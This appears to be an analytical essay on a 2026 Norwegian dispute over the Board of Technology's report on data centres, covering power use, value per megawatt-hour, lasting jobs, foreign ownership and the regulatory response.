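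The group had six members, mostly academics and researchers, and none from a commercial data-centre company. One member, Sverre Gotaas, chairs the council and runs the industrial park at Herøya. Traditional industry competes with data centres for power, and Herøya's industry association called for stricter rules as soon as the findings became public. Frisch did not mention this connection, which is at least as relevant as Frisch's own ties to the data-centre industry. Tennøe began the reply by raising those ties.

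### A launch in two stages

The Board gave the media a summary before publishing the full report. NRK, the public broadcaster, ran the main findings on 29 September, and outsiders could not check the calculations until the report came out about a week later. *Datasenterindustrien slakter Teknologirådet* (Resvoll, 2026) reports that Reynir Jóhannesson, who heads the industry body Norsk Datasenterindustri, objected to this and to what he called outdated figures. In *Teknologirådets rapport gir ikke grunnlag for datasenterstopp*, Haraldsen (2026) defended the report but wrote that the early launch had done harm by prompting calls for an immediate halt to construction, for which the report gives no grounds.

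Øystein Eriksen Søreide, who leads the technology employers' association Abelia, called the Board's report a scare report. His example was its statement that data centres could in theory use over half of Norway's hydropower in 2036 (Wilhelmsen and Andreassen, 2026, *Abelia og Norsk Datasenterindustri kritiserer Teknologirådet*). That is a fair complaint. Menon Economics, a consultancy, drew up three scenarios for the government, and in the highest one data centres use 37 terawatt-hours in 2035 (Digi.no, 2026, *Rapport*). Norway used 139 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025 (Øvrebø, 2026, *Strømforbruket*), so even that scenario comes to just over a quarter of today's consumption. Nilsen also said that many projects in the queue will never go ahead.

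The Board replied that official forecasts had been too low. In 2024 the energy regulator, NVE, did not expect data centres to reach 4 terawatt-hours before 2030. They used 3.3 in 2025, and NVE has since raised its estimate for 2030 to 8. Growth has slowed, however. According to metering data in Tu.no's *Datasentrenes strømforbruk er nesten firedoblet på tre år*, data centres used 59 per cent more power in 2025 than in 2024, but only 7.8 per cent more in the first eight months of 2026 than in the same months of 2025. Tennøe's claim that the industry is growing at record speed holds for applications for grid capacity but not for this year's power use.

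### Frisch's case for abolition

Frisch's main argument is that the Board should have waited for newer figures. The Board had written, based on 2023 figures from Statistics Norway, that data centres create less value than traditional power-intensive industry. About two weeks after the report came out, Statistics Norway published figures for 2024, which showed value creation from data centres 41 per cent higher and just below the level for power-intensive industry. According to Frisch, this removed the entire basis for the Board's main conclusion.

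Frisch also considered the comparison unfair because traditional industry gets subsidised power and pays very little electricity tax. The Board had also left out the fast-growing companies that supply data centres. It expected most of these suppliers' work to disappear after construction. Frisch expected it to grow, because data centres have to replace servers and processors every three to five years and rebuild their cooling and power systems along the way. Suppliers now provide about 88 per cent of the jobs in oil and gas and about 77 per cent in power-intensive industry.

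As for foreign ownership, the founders of data-centre companies had tried hard to find Norwegian investors, but foreigners saw the potential. American capital had also paid for Norway's oil industry, and 92 per cent of the investment in Norsk Hydro, the industrial company founded in 1905, came from abroad. Frisch wrote that a Board of Technology with the same attitude would have opposed both.

Finally, Frisch pointed to the Board's record. In 2021 it had said Norway was well placed to develop a substantial hydrogen industry, and in 2022 that batteries were one of the country's most promising green industries. Frisch presented both as misjudgements without explaining what had gone wrong, presumably because readers knew that both industries had disappointed.

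Together, these are serious charges against a body that can only advise. Politicians and journalists act on the Board's conclusions because they trust its judgement. If it publicises findings before anyone can check them, relies on old figures for a fast-moving industry and has been wrong about industrial policy before, its advice could be worse than none. Frisch was attacking the Board on both quality and timing, which Tennøe had told the Rathenau Instituut were essential to its influence.

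But a Board that was too enthusiastic about hydrogen and batteries does not sound like one that would have tried to stop Norsk Hydro. Frisch also used three reports to argue for abolishing the Board without saying who should advise the Storting instead, or why better checking would not be enough. The 2011 evaluation, though old, had found the Board competent and credible.

### Value per megawatt-hour

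Tennøe answered that Frisch did not seem to have read the report. He said that power-intensive industry had created far more value per megawatt-hour than data centres in recent years, and that the update showed this lead had shrunk but not disappeared.

Frisch wrote only of "value creation", but the 41 per cent must refer to value per unit of power, as Tennøe assumed, because the total for a small industry like data centres could not be close to the total for all of Norway's power-intensive industry. Data centres also used about 45 per cent more power in 2024 than in 2023, so their total value creation must have roughly doubled.

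Neither Frisch nor Tennøe gave the amounts in kroner, but the percentages allow a rough estimate. If the figure for power-intensive industry stayed the same, the figure for data centres rose from about 70 per cent of that amount in 2023 to almost the same amount in 2024.

Tennøe is right that the update does not overturn the conclusion. Power-intensive industry is still ahead, and capacity would be scarce even if data centres were slightly ahead, so the case for choosing between them does not depend on the ranking. But the update does weaken what the public had heard, as Frisch says. NRK had reported that value creation was considerably lower in data centres than in traditional industry, and on this measure the claim was out of date within a month. The Board had planned to publish by the summer, so another two weeks would have mattered little, though it is unclear whether it knew that new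 figures were coming.

Tennøe did not respond to the point about subsidies, one of Frisch's best. Value creation is roughly what a company earns minus what it pays for goods and services, including power. Cheap power therefore raises industry's figure, and the gap is so small that correcting for the subsidies could put data centres ahead.

For 2025, Menon put direct value creation at 3.2 billion kroner and power use at 3.2 terawatt-hours, which comes to 1,000 kroner per megawatt-hour. Sævold (2026) reported in *Nkom-rapport* that four cryptocurrency miners used about 40 per cent of all data-centre power that year. If the miners had created no value, the other data centres would have created almost 1,700 kroner per megawatt-hour. The ordinary data centres that Frisch defends therefore probably create more value per megawatt-hour than the average, but the difference is also a good reason to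 select between projects, as the Board proposes.

### Lasting jobs and suppliers

Tennøe called value per megawatt-hour only one data point and asked how many jobs remain after construction. The answer seems to be several hundred. Resvoll (2026) reports in *Datasenterboomen gir milliardinntekter* that owners and operators employed 425 full-time equivalents in 2025. Menon counted about 600 people at the operators that year, and Statistics Norway counted 677 in the industry in 2024. Menon also found that data centres employ no more people per megawatt than power-intensive industry.

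Construction creates far more jobs, several thousand according to Bredin and Løndal, but most of them are temporary. Frisch argues that regular replacement and rebuilding will keep suppliers busy afterwards. But Frisch gave the suppliers' share of jobs only for oil and gas and for power-intensive industry, not for data centres, so it is hard to say how much of the work would continue if construction slowed.

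Counting suppliers would not necessarily help data centres in the comparison either. By Frisch's own figures, nearly 60 per cent of the value that power-intensive industry generates arises outside the industrial companies. Including it would make industry's figure about two and a half times as large. Resvoll (2026), in *Rapport*, reports that researchers at SINTEF and NTNU also concluded in August 2026 that data centres create less local value than power-intensive industry. Both institutions employ a member of the Board's expert group, so this evidence is not entirely independent.

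### Foreign owners and the laws after 1905

The Board calculated that foreigners own 90.6 per cent of Norway's data-centre capacity. Menon's analysis, published the day before Tennøe's reply, linked 94 per cent of the value creation to foreign owners. Frisch accepted the Board's figure and disputed only whether it was a problem.

Tennøe thought it was, for three reasons. Most of the income from the digital services goes to the big technology companies, the tax base in Norway is narrow, and a data centre on Norwegian soil may not be under Norwegian control if its owner has to obey American law. Frisch's historical examples don't address the third reason, because the foreign investors in Norsk Hydro did not hold Norwegians' data.

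Tennøe also thought Frisch had left out half the history. When foreign companies bought up Norwegian waterfalls at the start of the twentieth century, the Storting responded with the "panic law" of 1906 and then the concession laws, which made buyers apply for permission and accept conditions. One condition was reversion, which meant that the waterfall and the power plant went to the state without payment when the concession ran out. The oil companies later had to include Norwegian partners, share their expertise and use Norwegian suppliers. This is a good answer to Frisch, because the thriving oil and gas supplier industry Frisch cited owes something to those demands. However, a data centre can go to another country for grid capacity more easily than a company could for a waterfall.

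Tennøe responded to that worry by saying that other countries are also making demands. By his account, Denmark has temporarily stopped all new grid connections and decided to change its system, Finland is revising how it allocates capacity and has removed tax advantages, and Ireland requires new data centres to bring their own power generation. He gave no sources for these claims. He added that none of the three has ruled out data centres, which understates Denmark's temporary but complete stop. He argued that more developers will turn to Norway if it alone makes no demands.

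### The political response

Frisch is not known to have replied, and no party or minister is known to have taken up the proposal to abolish the Board. The politicians who responded focused more on data centres. The left-wing party Rødt demanded stricter regulation when the draft findings appeared, and Torgeir Micaelsen, the Labour minister for digitalisation, wanted controlled growth that served Norwegian interests. By 30 September he had also announced that the government was preparing a white paper with stricter rules.

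The Board's influence on this is hard to judge. According to Tennøe, a majority in the Storting had already asked the government in March to assess the public benefit of new data centres, and the white paper was under way before the full report came out.

Tennøe promised that by the end of 2026 the expert group would propose a method for setting priorities. No such proposal was known by early December. The proposal will be harder to write than the first report, because the group will have to decide how much digital sovereignty is worth compared with jobs or surplus heat.
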